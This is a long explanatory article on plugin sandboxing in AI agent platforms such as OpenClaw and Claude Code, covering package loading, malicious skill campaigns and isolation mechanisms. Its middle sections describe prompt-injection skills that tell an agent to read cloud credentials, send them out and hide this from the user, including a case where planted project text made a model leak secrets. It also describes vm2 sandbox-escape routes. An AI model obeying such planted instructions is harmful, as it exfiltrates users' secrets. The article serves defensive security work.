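# Plugin sandboxing in AI agent platforms, and why it does not contain malicious packages or eval

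## Plugins, packages and sandboxes: the background

An agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, accounts and files so that it can act for a user, for example by answering email or moving a meeting. Users can extend most such platforms with plugins, which almost anyone can write. Running a stranger's program without giving it access to everything on the machine is an old problem in computer security. The usual solution is a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can read, write, run or contact. Not every platform sandboxes its plugins. According to *Plugin internals*, part of the documentation for the popular open-source agent platform OpenClaw, native plugins run inside the platform's own process without a sandbox. Where a platform does have a sandbox, its effectiveness depends less on the language model than on how ordinary programs load and run other people's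 code.

### From a request to an effect

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Here, a tool is a program with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that sends an email or writes a file. An invented example illustrates the steps of the loop described in the paper. A user with a calendar plugin types "Move Thursday's review to Friday at ten".

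The message arrives at the host, the platform's process, which holds its credentials and loads or starts plugins. The host checks that the sender is allowed to give it instructions. It then assembles a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation, any stored notes about the user and a description of each available tool, including the calendar plugin's tools for finding and changing events. The model replies with structured text naming the event-finding tool and its arguments. The host parses that text, runs the plugin's function, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list to the model again. The model then replies with a call to the event-changing tool. The plugin's code contacts the calendar company's server with the user's access token, and the server moves the meeting. The host adds the confirmation to the list and calls the model once more, and the model writes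 a closing sentence for the user.

The model produced only text. Ordinary code did everything that touched the account, using whatever access the host had given it. Code must also enforce any limit that has to hold. A platform can put "never delete events" in the prompt, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such guidance, and later text in the conversation can override it.

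### What users install

A plugin is an installable extension that adds tools, hooks, services or instructions to an agent platform. A hook is a function that the host calls at a set point, such as just before it builds a prompt. A plugin's manifest is a file that lists its contents and, on some platforms, the permissions it needs. Formats used to differ between platforms. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* presents a shared format that the web-hosting company developed with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. A plugin in this format is a folder with a manifest called `plugin.json` and fixed places for skills and MCP servers. The manifest requires only two fields, the format version and the plugin's name. Each platform sets its own policy, so a valid manifest in this format does not specify what the plugin should be able to access.

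A skill is a packaged set of written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts. The instructions are only advice, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the rest of the conversation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common convention for describing and calling them. It may run on the user's machine as a separate process or on someone else's server.

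*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these extensions with older ones. In its table, browser extensions run in a sandbox, while MCP servers, skills and npm packages get full code execution after minimal vetting.

Packages are the least visible item on that list because users rarely choose them. A package is a unit of reusable code published to a registry. For JavaScript, npm is both the main registry and the program that installs packages from it. A dependency is a package that other code needs, and a transitive dependency is one brought in by another package.

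Suppose the invented calendar plugin uses four packages: one to make web requests, one to read calendar files, one to handle time zones and one to work out repeating events. These depend on other packages, which depend on others in turn, and the four bring in 14, 9, 5 and 8 more respectively. The plugin therefore arrives with 40 packages. Its author chose four and may never have heard of the other 36. The host is a bigger program and loads 600 packages. Despite all this code, the plugin needs access to only one folder, where it keeps exported calendars, and one internet domain, which belongs to the calendar company.

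The author can pin the four packages by recording an exact version, commit or content hash for each, but the other 36 can still change. As Node.js' *Security Best Practices* warns, pinning a dependency does not pin its own dependencies, and the remedy is a lockfile, which pins the whole tree.

### How Node.js loads a package

Node.js is the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and OpenClaw, among others, loads its plugins with it. The loading procedure matters because it decides what a package can reach. According to Node.js' *Modules*, a call such as `require('timezones')` goes through these steps:

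1. If the name belongs to a built-in module, such as the one for reading files, Node.js returns that module.
2. Otherwise it looks in a folder named `node_modules` beside the file that made the call, then in the one belonging to the parent directory, and so on up to the root of the file system.
3. It wraps the text of the file it finds in a function and runs that function from top to bottom.
4. It stores the resulting object in a cache. Later calls that lead to the same file get the same object, and the code does not run again.

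The wrapper keeps a file's top-level variables private, so that two packages can both have a variable called `count`, but it doesn't restrict what the code can do. Node.js also passes each wrapped file a `require` function, which any package can use to load the built-in modules for files, network connections and starting other programs.

Packages can also affect one another. They share JavaScript's standard objects, so if one package replaces the `push` method of arrays, every other package in the process calls the replacement. A package can also store an object in the cache under the name `fs`, and later calls to `require('fs')` then return that object instead of the real file module, although `require('node:fs')` still returns the real one. Node.js has a newer module system with different loading rules, but code loaded through it runs in the same process.

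The operating system grants access to processes and user accounts. It does not separate the 600 packages inside a process, so each of them can normally do whatever the process can. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for access that code has merely because of the process or user account it runs in. This includes access to the user's files, the network and environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Many programs keep their passwords and API keys in these variables. The makers of Deno, who promote it as a rival to Node.js, list all of these as open to any Node.js dependency, and the Node.js project agrees. The threat model in Node.js' *Security* counts all code that someone asks Node.js to run as trusted, including npm dependencies, and such code "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". The project therefore does not count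 a malicious package as a vulnerability in Node.js.

An operator who starts Node.js with the `--permission` flag can deny the process access to files or the network, or stop it from starting other programs. The flag is off by default and applies to the whole process, so an operator cannot give a time-zone package fewer permissions than the other packages in that process. Node.js' *Permissions* describes the feature as a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from doing damage by accident, and warns that malicious code can bypass it.

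The alternative to ambient authority is to give code specific permissions one at a time, such as reading one folder or contacting one domain. Each such permission is a capability. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it.

### Code that runs at odd moments

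So far, code has run because a program loaded it. Two other routes matter for plugins, and both are easy to overlook.

A lifecycle script is a command in a package that the package manager can run during installation. It sits in the package's `package.json` file:

```
"name": "hello-package", "version": "1.0.0",
"scripts": { "postinstall": "echo Hello" }
```

When a user installs this package, npm passes `echo Hello` to the system's command shell, which prints `Hello`. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, the install stages are `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, in that order, and the command can start any executable file, in any language. The legitimate use is compiling code for the user's machine.

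For years npm automatically ran the install scripts of every dependency. Since version 12, introduced in July 2026, it runs them only where the project has explicitly allowed it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that version 12 also stops npm from automatically compiling packages that contain a build file named `binding.gyp`. This used to happen even when the package had no install script, so a search for scripts would miss it. The new default improves security for anyone who has upgraded, but only during installation. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* points out that a package's top-level statements still run when a program loads it.

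Dynamic code evaluation means turning a string into running code. JavaScript's best-known means of doing it is `eval`, and MDN's *eval()*, a page in the standard web reference, has an example much like this one:

```
const text = "2 + 2";
console.log(eval(text)); // prints 4
```

The `Function` constructor does a similar job by building a function from a string. The example above is safe because the programmer wrote the string. If the string comes from a plugin, a web page or a model's reply, whoever wrote it has written part of the program, and that part normally runs with the authority of the process that evaluates it. Any package in a Node.js process can use `eval` on text it fetches later, so a reviewer who has read every file of a package may still not know all the code it will run.

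### What a sandbox can and cannot constrain

The boundary of a plugin sandbox separates the sandboxed code from the host and includes every call between them. Plugins need these calls because a calendar plugin, for example, would be useless if it could reach nothing outside the sandbox. A broker usually handles the calls. It is host code that checks a plugin's requests and performs the permitted ones. An escape is a flaw that lets sandboxed code act outside the boundary. Builders can put the boundary around a separate process, a virtual machine or a compartment, among other options. A compartment gives a piece of JavaScript its own global environment inside a process, with access only to the objects it is given.

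The standard for judging any of these is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's recommendations and set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that user or program may do. The mechanism that carries out the checks must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

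Anderson showed how demanding this is with a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

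He also concluded, importantly for plugins, that any program exempt from the checks is part of the security apparatus and must be just as tamper-proof and open to analysis. The whole apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, meaning all the code that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Pirch and colleagues recount that operating system designers have tried to shrink it since the late 1970s by moving whatever they could out of the privileged core.

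The invented platform has a large trusted computing base. It includes the operating system, Node.js, the broker and the 600 packages that the host loads, which nobody has analysed completely. The packages are included because they share a process with the broker, and any of them can alter objects that the broker's checks rely on.

A plugin sandbox therefore constrains only code that runs inside it, and only when that code uses resources whose every access the sandbox checks. Pirch and colleagues similarly write that sandboxing works only "if all relevant effects are mediated". They describe IronClaw, an agent platform built with security as a main aim, which runs tools in a WebAssembly runtime that confines them to a workspace folder and a list of approved web addresses. This sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, so tools that arrive through an MCP server run outside it.

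A sandbox can restrict the calendar plugin and its 40 packages to the one folder and the one domain. An attacker who takes over the time-zone package can then ruin the exported calendars or send them to the calendar company's domain, but cannot read the user's email. This limit no longer holds if the plugin can also run unconfined shell commands, since those commands can read files and open connections that the sandbox never checks.

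If the attacker instead takes over one of the host's 600 packages, the sandbox makes no difference, because that code runs outside it. The sandbox also doesn't contain a lifecycle script in one of the plugin's own 40 packages if the host installs the plugin under its normal user account and lets the script run. Nor does it help if the plugin sends a string across the boundary as data, such as a rule for filtering events, and the host passes that string to `eval`.

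## What a plugin sandbox protects against, and which code it covers

Malicious skills for OpenClaw appeared within weeks of its release. They are the best evidence of what a sandbox has to stop, but much of the harm they do comes from code that a plugin sandbox does not cover.

### Malicious skills in the marketplaces

ClawHub, a public marketplace, is the main source of skills for OpenClaw. At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then listed there. Its researcher Oren Yomtov searched with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding himself. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign that it named ClawHavoc.

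The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking instructions with a "Prerequisites" section that told users to install a helper program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, because antivirus scanners cannot look inside one. Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal. The command downloaded a program that steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other machines. Seventeen of the skills posed as tools for Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, so a user who wanted something like the invented calendar plugin could easily have picked one.

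Six skills fell outside the campaign. Two of them did search a prediction market, but each search also opened a remote shell for the attacker. Another was disguised as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's file of keys to an outside address.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) gives a count of 386 malicious skills for roughly the same days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* attributes the report to the vulnerability researcher Paul McCarty. His team searched ClawHub using their experience with malicious npm packages, and traced the skills to seven accounts, one of which had published 354. The count is rougher than Koi's. The report marks three of the listed skills as not malicious, and it gives no total for the skills examined, so it does not support a rate of 386 out of 2,857. Most of the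 386 also point to the same fake helper program that Koi describes, so adding the two counts would count many skills twice.

Other teams were looking for malicious skills at the same time. By 5 February the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Publishing them took almost no effort, since ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk ran automated checks on 3,984 skills and then confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. They did not have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub, compared skills with a standard list of risks for language-model applications.

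Academic surveys were broader. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu et al.) scanned two other registries for anything that looked unsafe, whether or not the skill's author meant harm. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026), a later study of the same registries, looked only for deliberate abuse. Its scanner flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious. The team ran each one in a container with fake keys as bait, and monitored its files, network traffic and system calls. Two researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 skills that did something suspicious.

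*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a similar sequence of scanning, running and manual review on a copy of ClawHub from April. *MalSkills* (2026) describes scanning and manual review across seven registries. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, published ClawHub's own automated verdicts as of 31 May.

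| Survey | Skills examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 on two other registries | at least one weakness | 26.1% |
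| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on the same two registries | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 on seven registries | 400 confirmed malicious | about 0.3% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 confirmed malicious | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 malicious by automated verdict | 0.31% |

The shares run from 0.16% to 26.1%, mostly because the teams counted different things. The 26.1% includes careless work, such as failing to pin dependencies. Koc and colleagues list another 25,504 skills as "suspicious", but such a label often means a skill asks for a lot of access, which may be legitimate.

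Repeated uploads also distort the figures. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills in the April copy of ClawHub. McCarty had already found one of those accounts in February, with the same 354 skills. All but six of Koi's 341 came from ClawHavoc. The malicious share of listings therefore largely reflects how often a few attackers uploaded skills.

Which skills get flagged also depends on the scanner. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the same skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. Just 0.69% of the whole collection was flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners examining different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware in bundled files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines the instructions and the access that a skill requests. Running the code gives firmer evidence, but Liu, Chen and colleagues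 stopped each container after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before misbehaving would have passed.

ClawHub responded to the early campaigns by adding automated screening, which helped but did not end the problem. Between February and May, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One hid its payload in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, since many scanners skip very large files.

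Attackers have also run campaigns on other registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had cloned skills on skills.sh, waited for the harmless copies to gather installs and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family had 1.7 million installs, though that is not the number of users.

Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the most recent campaign, TrojanPony, began in July and distributes a Windows password stealer in fake copies of popular coding skills. On 26 November the security company AIR still counted 487 public repositories carrying the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). One infected skill was on skills.sh and had passed three separate security audits. A builder who relies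 on marketplace screening can expect some malicious plugins to get through and run.

### What a sandbox does about each harm

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of real samples sorted by behaviour. Of its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 used a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc.

The table below covers six kinds of harm, assuming that the calendar plugin's own code runs in a sandbox that has no flaws and can reach only one folder and one domain.

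| Harm | Reported example | Effect of the plugin sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | A weather skill sent OpenClaw's keys to an outside address (Koi) | **Limits it.** Other programs' keys are out of reach, but the plugin's own calendar token is not |
| Download of a second program | 607 of 703 skills demanded a fake prerequisite (Guo and colleagues) | **Stops it** when plugin code attempts the download from an unapproved domain. **Does not touch it** when the user or the agent does the downloading |
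| Persistence | Auto-updater skills set up scheduled jobs (Unit 42) | **Stops it** if the plugin cannot write to schedules, startup files or the platform's settings |
| Tampering with other plugins or the agent | A helper script rewrote the agent's prompt (Guo and colleagues) | **Stops it** if plugins share no process and no writable folder |
| Resource exhaustion | Cryptomining in researchers' test samples (Guo and colleagues) | **Limits it** if the sandbox caps processor time, memory and disk space |
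| Instructions that misdirect the model | A finance skill steered users to affiliate links (Unit 42) | **Does not touch it** |

The fake prerequisite deserves the most attention because it is common. If the user pastes the command into a terminal, the malware runs under the user's own account without involving the agent platform. If the agent runs the command with its shell tool, the outcome depends on that tool's limits. A sandbox around the plugin's JavaScript makes no difference in either case. Builders who assume the threat is hostile plugin code can easily spend most of their effort on a less common attack.

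Preventing persistence depends partly on protecting the right files, which include the agent's own settings as well as the operating system's startup folder. Guo and colleagues describe a skill called `project-init`, whose setup script wrote a hook into Claude Code's settings file. Every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Unit 42 similarly found that scheduled jobs created by auto-updater skills kept running after the user had removed the skill, because uninstalling a plugin does not undo what it has written elsewhere.

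A plugin that can write only to its own folder can still change itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for agents with 1.5 million users at the time. Moltbook's skill regularly downloads new copies of its own instructions, so whoever runs the website can change what those agents do. A sandbox prevents this kind of silent change by making the plugin's installed files read-only and giving the plugin a separate folder for data.

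Reported tampering targets the agent more often than other plugins. In the prompt-rewriting case, the new text contained instructions for the agent to collect prompts from other agents and spread to them. One skill that *ClawdPwned* lists put attacker-controlled text into the agent's memory, the stored notes that the host adds to later prompts. Other plugins can be tampered with in much the same way, since a script that can write to the folder of installed skills can edit any skill in it.

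Resource exhaustion seems to be rare in practice, and none of the campaigns above depended on it, but it is easy to do. Guo and colleagues generated 149 skills with code for cryptomining, flooding a server with traffic or creating endless processes, and 147 of them worked when an agent ran them. File and network rules don't stop an endless loop, so the sandbox needs separate caps on resource use.

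### Why instructions work through the agent's own authority

The last row of the table has a different cause from the others. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Benjamin Kapner, 18 August 2026) illustrates it with a skill for checking a project's configuration. In the malicious version, one added paragraph tells the model to read the user's cloud credentials first, supposedly to choose the right settings, and to include them in a web request. It also tells the model not to mention this to the user.

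The attack uses the same loop that moved the meeting in the earlier example. The host adds the skill's text to the prompt, and the model outputs a call to the file-reading tool, naming the credentials file. The host confirms that the agent may read files and opens this one with the user's authority. The model then outputs a second call, for a web request containing the file's contents. The skill supplies only text, so a sandbox has no plugin code to confine. The host can't reliably trace the calls to a stranger's file, because a tool call does not record which part of the prompt led to it.

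Two of Unit 42's cases needed no malware because the agents' access already allowed what they did. A skill called `money-radar` gave advice on banks and brokerages. Each time it was used, it instructed the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's website and use the affiliate links there, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation. Another skill, `letssendit`, led agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, and the operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to them.

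Estimates of how common such attacks are vary widely. Guo and colleagues put only 12 of their 703 skills in the categories for attacks on the agent itself, and call prompt injection, their term for manipulative instructions, nearly absent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of their 76 confirmed cases. Most of this difference probably comes from their definitions. The Snyk team counts any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, including a demand to install a fake helper. Guo and colleagues classify the same demand as malware because that is what it delivers.

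Limits on the agent's tools help here. If the file-reading tool cannot open the credentials file, an instruction to read it fails, however it is worded. But the agent needs some access to be useful, and an instruction can make it misuse that access, for example by deleting the user's meetings.

### Listing the code and where it runs

Anyone who builds or judges a plugin sandbox should find out which code runs inside it before looking at the quality of the boundary. That takes an inventory:

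1. List every class of code: the host, the host's packages, the plugin's entry file, its packages, its lifecycle scripts, its hooks, its MCP servers, its skill scripts and any code that the model writes during a conversation.
2. Find out what starts each one, and when. Check installation, start-up, tool calls and updates separately.
3. Record the process it runs in and the user account that the process belongs to.
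4. Record the secrets within its reach. These are the ones in the process's memory and environment variables, plus those in every file that the account can read and no sandbox hides.
5. Mark whether the plugin sandbox covers it.

The third step often determines the result of the fourth, since code in the same process normally has access to the same secrets. Watching what actually starts is also better than relying on the manifest. In the shared Agent Plugins format, for instance, the manifest cannot list skills or MCP servers, and a platform may keep hooks in a directory that other platforms ignore.

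Suppose the calendar plugin's entry file and 40 packages run in the sandbox. The plugin also has a hook that adds today's events to each prompt, and the host loads the hook's file itself because the hook has to alter the prompt. The host starts the plugin's MCP server, which finds meeting rooms, as an ordinary program. The plugin also includes a skill with a script that prints a weekly plan, which the agent runs with its shell tool. The project's settings allow one package's lifecycle script to run at installation. The host's environment variables contain the model provider's API key and the user's email and calendar tokens, and the user's home folder contains SSH keys.

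| Code | Process | User account | Secrets within reach | In the plugin sandbox? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Host | User's own | API key, both tokens, SSH keys | No |
| Host's 600 packages | Host | User's own | API key, both tokens, SSH keys | No |
| Plugin entry file | Sandbox | Restricted | Calendar token | Yes |
| Plugin's 40 packages | Sandbox | Restricted | Calendar token | Yes |
| Lifecycle script | Shell started by npm | User's own | SSH keys, and any variables passed on by the host | No |
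| Hook | Host | User's own | API key, both tokens, SSH keys | No |
| MCP server | Its own | User's own | SSH keys, and any variables passed on by the host | No |
| Skill script | Shell started by the agent's tool | User's own | SSH keys, and any variables passed on by the host | No |
| Code written by the model | Shell started by the agent's tool | User's own | SSH keys, and any variables passed on by the host | No |

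The sandbox covers two of the nine rows, yet the platform's maker could truthfully advertise "sandboxed plugins". An attacker who controls the calendar plugin would put the malicious code in the hook.

The host could isolate the code in five of the seven uncovered rows. It could run the hook in the sandbox and accept only text from it. It could also start the MCP server there, and install packages in a temporary environment that holds no secrets. The agent's shell tool could have its own sandbox for skill scripts and model-written code. That second sandbox would need its own entries in the table, because a shell tool can usually access a whole project, whereas the calendar plugin needs one folder.

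The host and its packages have to stay outside the sandbox because the broker and the credentials are there. The safety of the host and its packages depends on choosing, pinning and removing packages.

### OpenClaw, Agent Plugins and Claude Code

OpenClaw's sandbox covers different rows from the one in the example. OpenClaw plugins run inside the host process, and a security advisory from March, listed in GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), confirms that they "are treated as trusted code". The advisory clarifies the status of a function that lets plugins run system commands and gives version 2026.2.19 as the fix, but upgrading does not move plugins into a sandbox. A plugin's entry file, its packages and any hooks it registers in the host therefore all have the host's authority.

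The optional sandbox confines tool execution, such as the agent's commands. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it is off by default, so commands run on the host machine without the user's approval. With the sandbox on, an operator can run them in a container or on another machine. OpenClaw then rejects any call that tries to run on the host instead, and if someone requests the sandbox when none is set up, the command fails. This is sensible because silently falling back to the host would give the operator a false sense of safety. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` prints where execution happens, which makes part of the inventory easy.

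OpenClaw also shows how a platform can avoid running install-time code on a remote machine. When it runs a session on a paired remote machine, it sends a sealed bundle of code, and the remote machine installs no packages and runs no lifecycle scripts. OpenClaw checks the bundle's content hash when it downloads the bundle, when it reads the manifest and each time it reuses the bundle.

OpenShell, one of the available sandbox systems, connects to OpenClaw as a plugin. Plugins run as trusted code in the host process, so the plugin that connects the sandbox is part of the trusted computing base, as is every other plugin in that process. A malicious calendar plugin would not need to escape the tool sandbox, because it would already be running in the same process as the code that controls the sandbox.

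Version 1.0.0 of the Agent Plugins specification leaves sandboxing to each platform, but it does limit which packaged files the host will open. For example, a plugin cannot tell the host to start an MCP server from `../bin/server`, which lies outside the plugin's folder. A link that leads outside the folder also fails. These rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so once a server is running, it can open any file that its user account can read.

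The host may pass all, some or none of its environment variables to an MCP server, so the same plugin may be able to read the user's API keys on one platform but not on another. Each plugin also gets a writable data folder, which the specification recommends for installed dependencies, among other things. Someone who reviews only the files that came with the plugin will miss any packages it installs there later. Because the host must keep this folder when the plugin is updated, a malicious package in it can survive an update to a clean version.

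The Agent Plugins format deliberately leaves out permissions, sandboxing requirements and checks on where a plugin came from, among other things. Three staff at Google, which joined the project in August 2026, defend these omissions in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026). They argue that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different responsibilities to their users. That is a fair reason to keep a packaging format small, but it also means that compatibility with Agent Plugins is no evidence of safety.

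The Red Hat article quoted above is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Kapner describes a marketplace with no central vetting, no code signing and no sandboxing of plugins while they run. Hooks can run shell commands at the start of every session, before the user types anything, and scripts run with the user's full permissions. He also describes updates as unpinned, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on its main branch at that moment.

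These statements date from 18 August, and Anthropic's current documentation should take precedence where it differs. It is worth checking there whether any shell sandbox also covers hooks, which account and environment variables hooks use, and what a plugin pin records. A sandbox for shell commands would cover skill scripts and model-written code, but it would cover hooks only if Claude Code ran them through it too. A pin is strong only if it records a commit or a content hash. Kapner advises installing from a tagged release where the plugin offers one. This is better than following the main branch, but someone with enough access to the repository can move an unprotected tag to different code.

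He also describes a problem that pinning would not solve, in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the user's project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel that the model treats as trusted. Researchers at Pluto Security planted text in these files, worded like ordinary project conventions. In their tests with Claude Opus 4.6, all five versions of the text made the model leak environment variables and local secrets. Anthropic closed the report, saying the plugin worked as designed because users are asked whether they trust a folder before Claude Code works in it. The plugin's own code was not malicious, so an inventory would reveal the problem only if it included the files that the hook reads.

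### The case for trusting installed plugins

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes a design for one operator, or a team whose members trust each other. Each operator or team has a separate host process, and preferably a separate user account or machine. Anyone who can change the host's settings counts as a trusted operator. A plugin inside the host process can change those settings, so OpenClaw is at least consistent in treating it as trusted code.

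Other arguments against sandboxing plugins are practical. People already install desktop programs that can read all their files. A plugin that adds a messaging service or rewrites prompts needs extensive access to the host, and a sandbox that allows this access may protect very little. Running the whole platform on a separate machine is simpler and limits the damage regardless of which code causes it. OpenClaw likewise treats its approval prompts as guardrails and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts where a strong boundary is needed.

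This position is weak because users decide whether to trust a plugin when they install it, and the plugin can change afterwards. The cloned skills on skills.sh were harmless at first. In September 2026 attackers compromised a genuine OpenClaw plugin from MemTensor, a company that makes memory software for agents. According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), they obtained publishing tokens through the company's release process and published malicious versions on npm. The malware ran when the host started or when the agent recalled a memory, and it stole cloud keys, access tokens and API keys from users who had done nothing careless in choosing the plugin.

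Running the host on a separate machine would have protected the files on the user's laptop, but not the credentials the attackers wanted, because the host needs those wherever it runs. Trust is a reasonable policy for a plugin that the operator wrote, or has reviewed and pinned together with its packages, but a poor one for a stranger's plugin that updates itself. A sandbox around the MemTensor plugin could have stopped it from reading the host's cloud keys and connecting to the attackers' server. The plugin would still have seen the user's prompts, because a memory plugin needs them to work.

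## Choosing the isolation mechanism

To keep a plugin from reaching the host's keys, a platform needs a mechanism that blocks every attempt. It can use features of JavaScript, the operating system or the processor's support for virtual machines. These options differ mainly in how much the plugin still shares with the host, since a flaw in a shared part can let the plugin escape. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

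| Mechanism | What enforces the boundary | What the plugin still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted JavaScript context | A separate set of global variables | Process, memory, thread and, very often, objects |
| Hardened compartment | Frozen standard objects and a limited global environment | Process, memory and thread |
| Worker thread | A separate JavaScript heap and a message channel | Process, user account, file and network access |
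| V8 isolate | A separate JavaScript heap with no built-in access to the system | Process and JavaScript engine |
| WebAssembly | Checks added by a compiler and its runtime | Usually the process |
| Restricted process | The operating system's kernel | Kernel |
| Container | The kernel, with a packaged file system | Kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A small part of the real kernel |
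| MicroVM | The processor and a hypervisor | Hardware and hypervisor |

This order comes from reasoning about what is shared, because there are few direct measurements. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The start-up time and memory figures below come from different machines and workloads, so they give a rough sense of scale but don't replace a builder's own measurements.

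### Why contexts in the same process fail

Node.js's built-in `vm` module runs a script with its own set of global variables. Node.js's *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and tells developers not to run untrusted code with it, even though the host can leave anything dangerous out of those variables.

Suppose the host gives the calendar plugin an object containing its settings. A JavaScript object normally links to the function that constructed it, and that function links to the `Function` constructor, which turns strings into code. Because the host created the settings object, the plugin can follow these links to the host's own `Function` constructor. Code built with it runs in the host's global environment, where it can load the file module and start programs, even if the host left those out of the plugin's variables.

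The same problem arises even if the host passes nothing in explicitly, because `vm` normally builds the new global environment from an object the host created. Errors, promises and callbacks can also carry host objects into the sandbox.

Sandboxes that don't use `vm` can fail in the same way. SCI, a Clojure interpreter, gives a script only a chosen set of functions and no file access by default. Borkent explains in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* that several of the default functions can read any property of a JavaScript value. A script can use one of them, meant for reading array elements, to get from a string to its constructor, and from there to code evaluation.

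### The record of vm2

The best-known attempt to repair this is vm2, a library that puts proxies between the sandbox and the host. A proxy is an object that intercepts every operation on another object, so vm2 can check or replace whatever passes between the two sides. To be safe, vm2 has to cover every route from one object to another, and JavaScript keeps adding new routes. Its maintainers write that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future".

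vm2 still had critical flaws in 2026. According to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, development stopped in 2023, but the library received an update in January 2026 to fix a critical escape through promise callbacks. In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) described an escape, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, that affected version 3.10.4 on Node.js 25 and needed no cooperation from the host. On 27 September, OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass* (2026) listed a critical flaw in the code that decides which outside modules a sandboxed script may load.

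GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists more than 40 entries for 2026. The count alone is weak evidence because it partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, and some entries concern time limits or leaked file paths. The causes of the flaws are more informative, especially since many entries describe ways around earlier fixes.

For example, one vm2 escape used promises created through an experimental WebAssembly feature. After the maintainers removed the two functions that created them, a researcher found another WebAssembly function that led to the same result. A separate escape appeared with Node.js 26, which included a newer version of its JavaScript engine, V8. The new version changed how V8 tracked modifications to promises, which undermined one of vm2's protections. An operator could therefore introduce a vulnerability by upgrading only Node.js.

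vm2 had similar problems with error objects. The maintainers wrote in their documentation that vm2 cleaned the `cause` property of errors, which can hold a reference to another object, but a researcher found that it didn't. After the fix, other people found two more ways to reach the same kind of host object, one through errors that contain themselves and one through an indirect function call.

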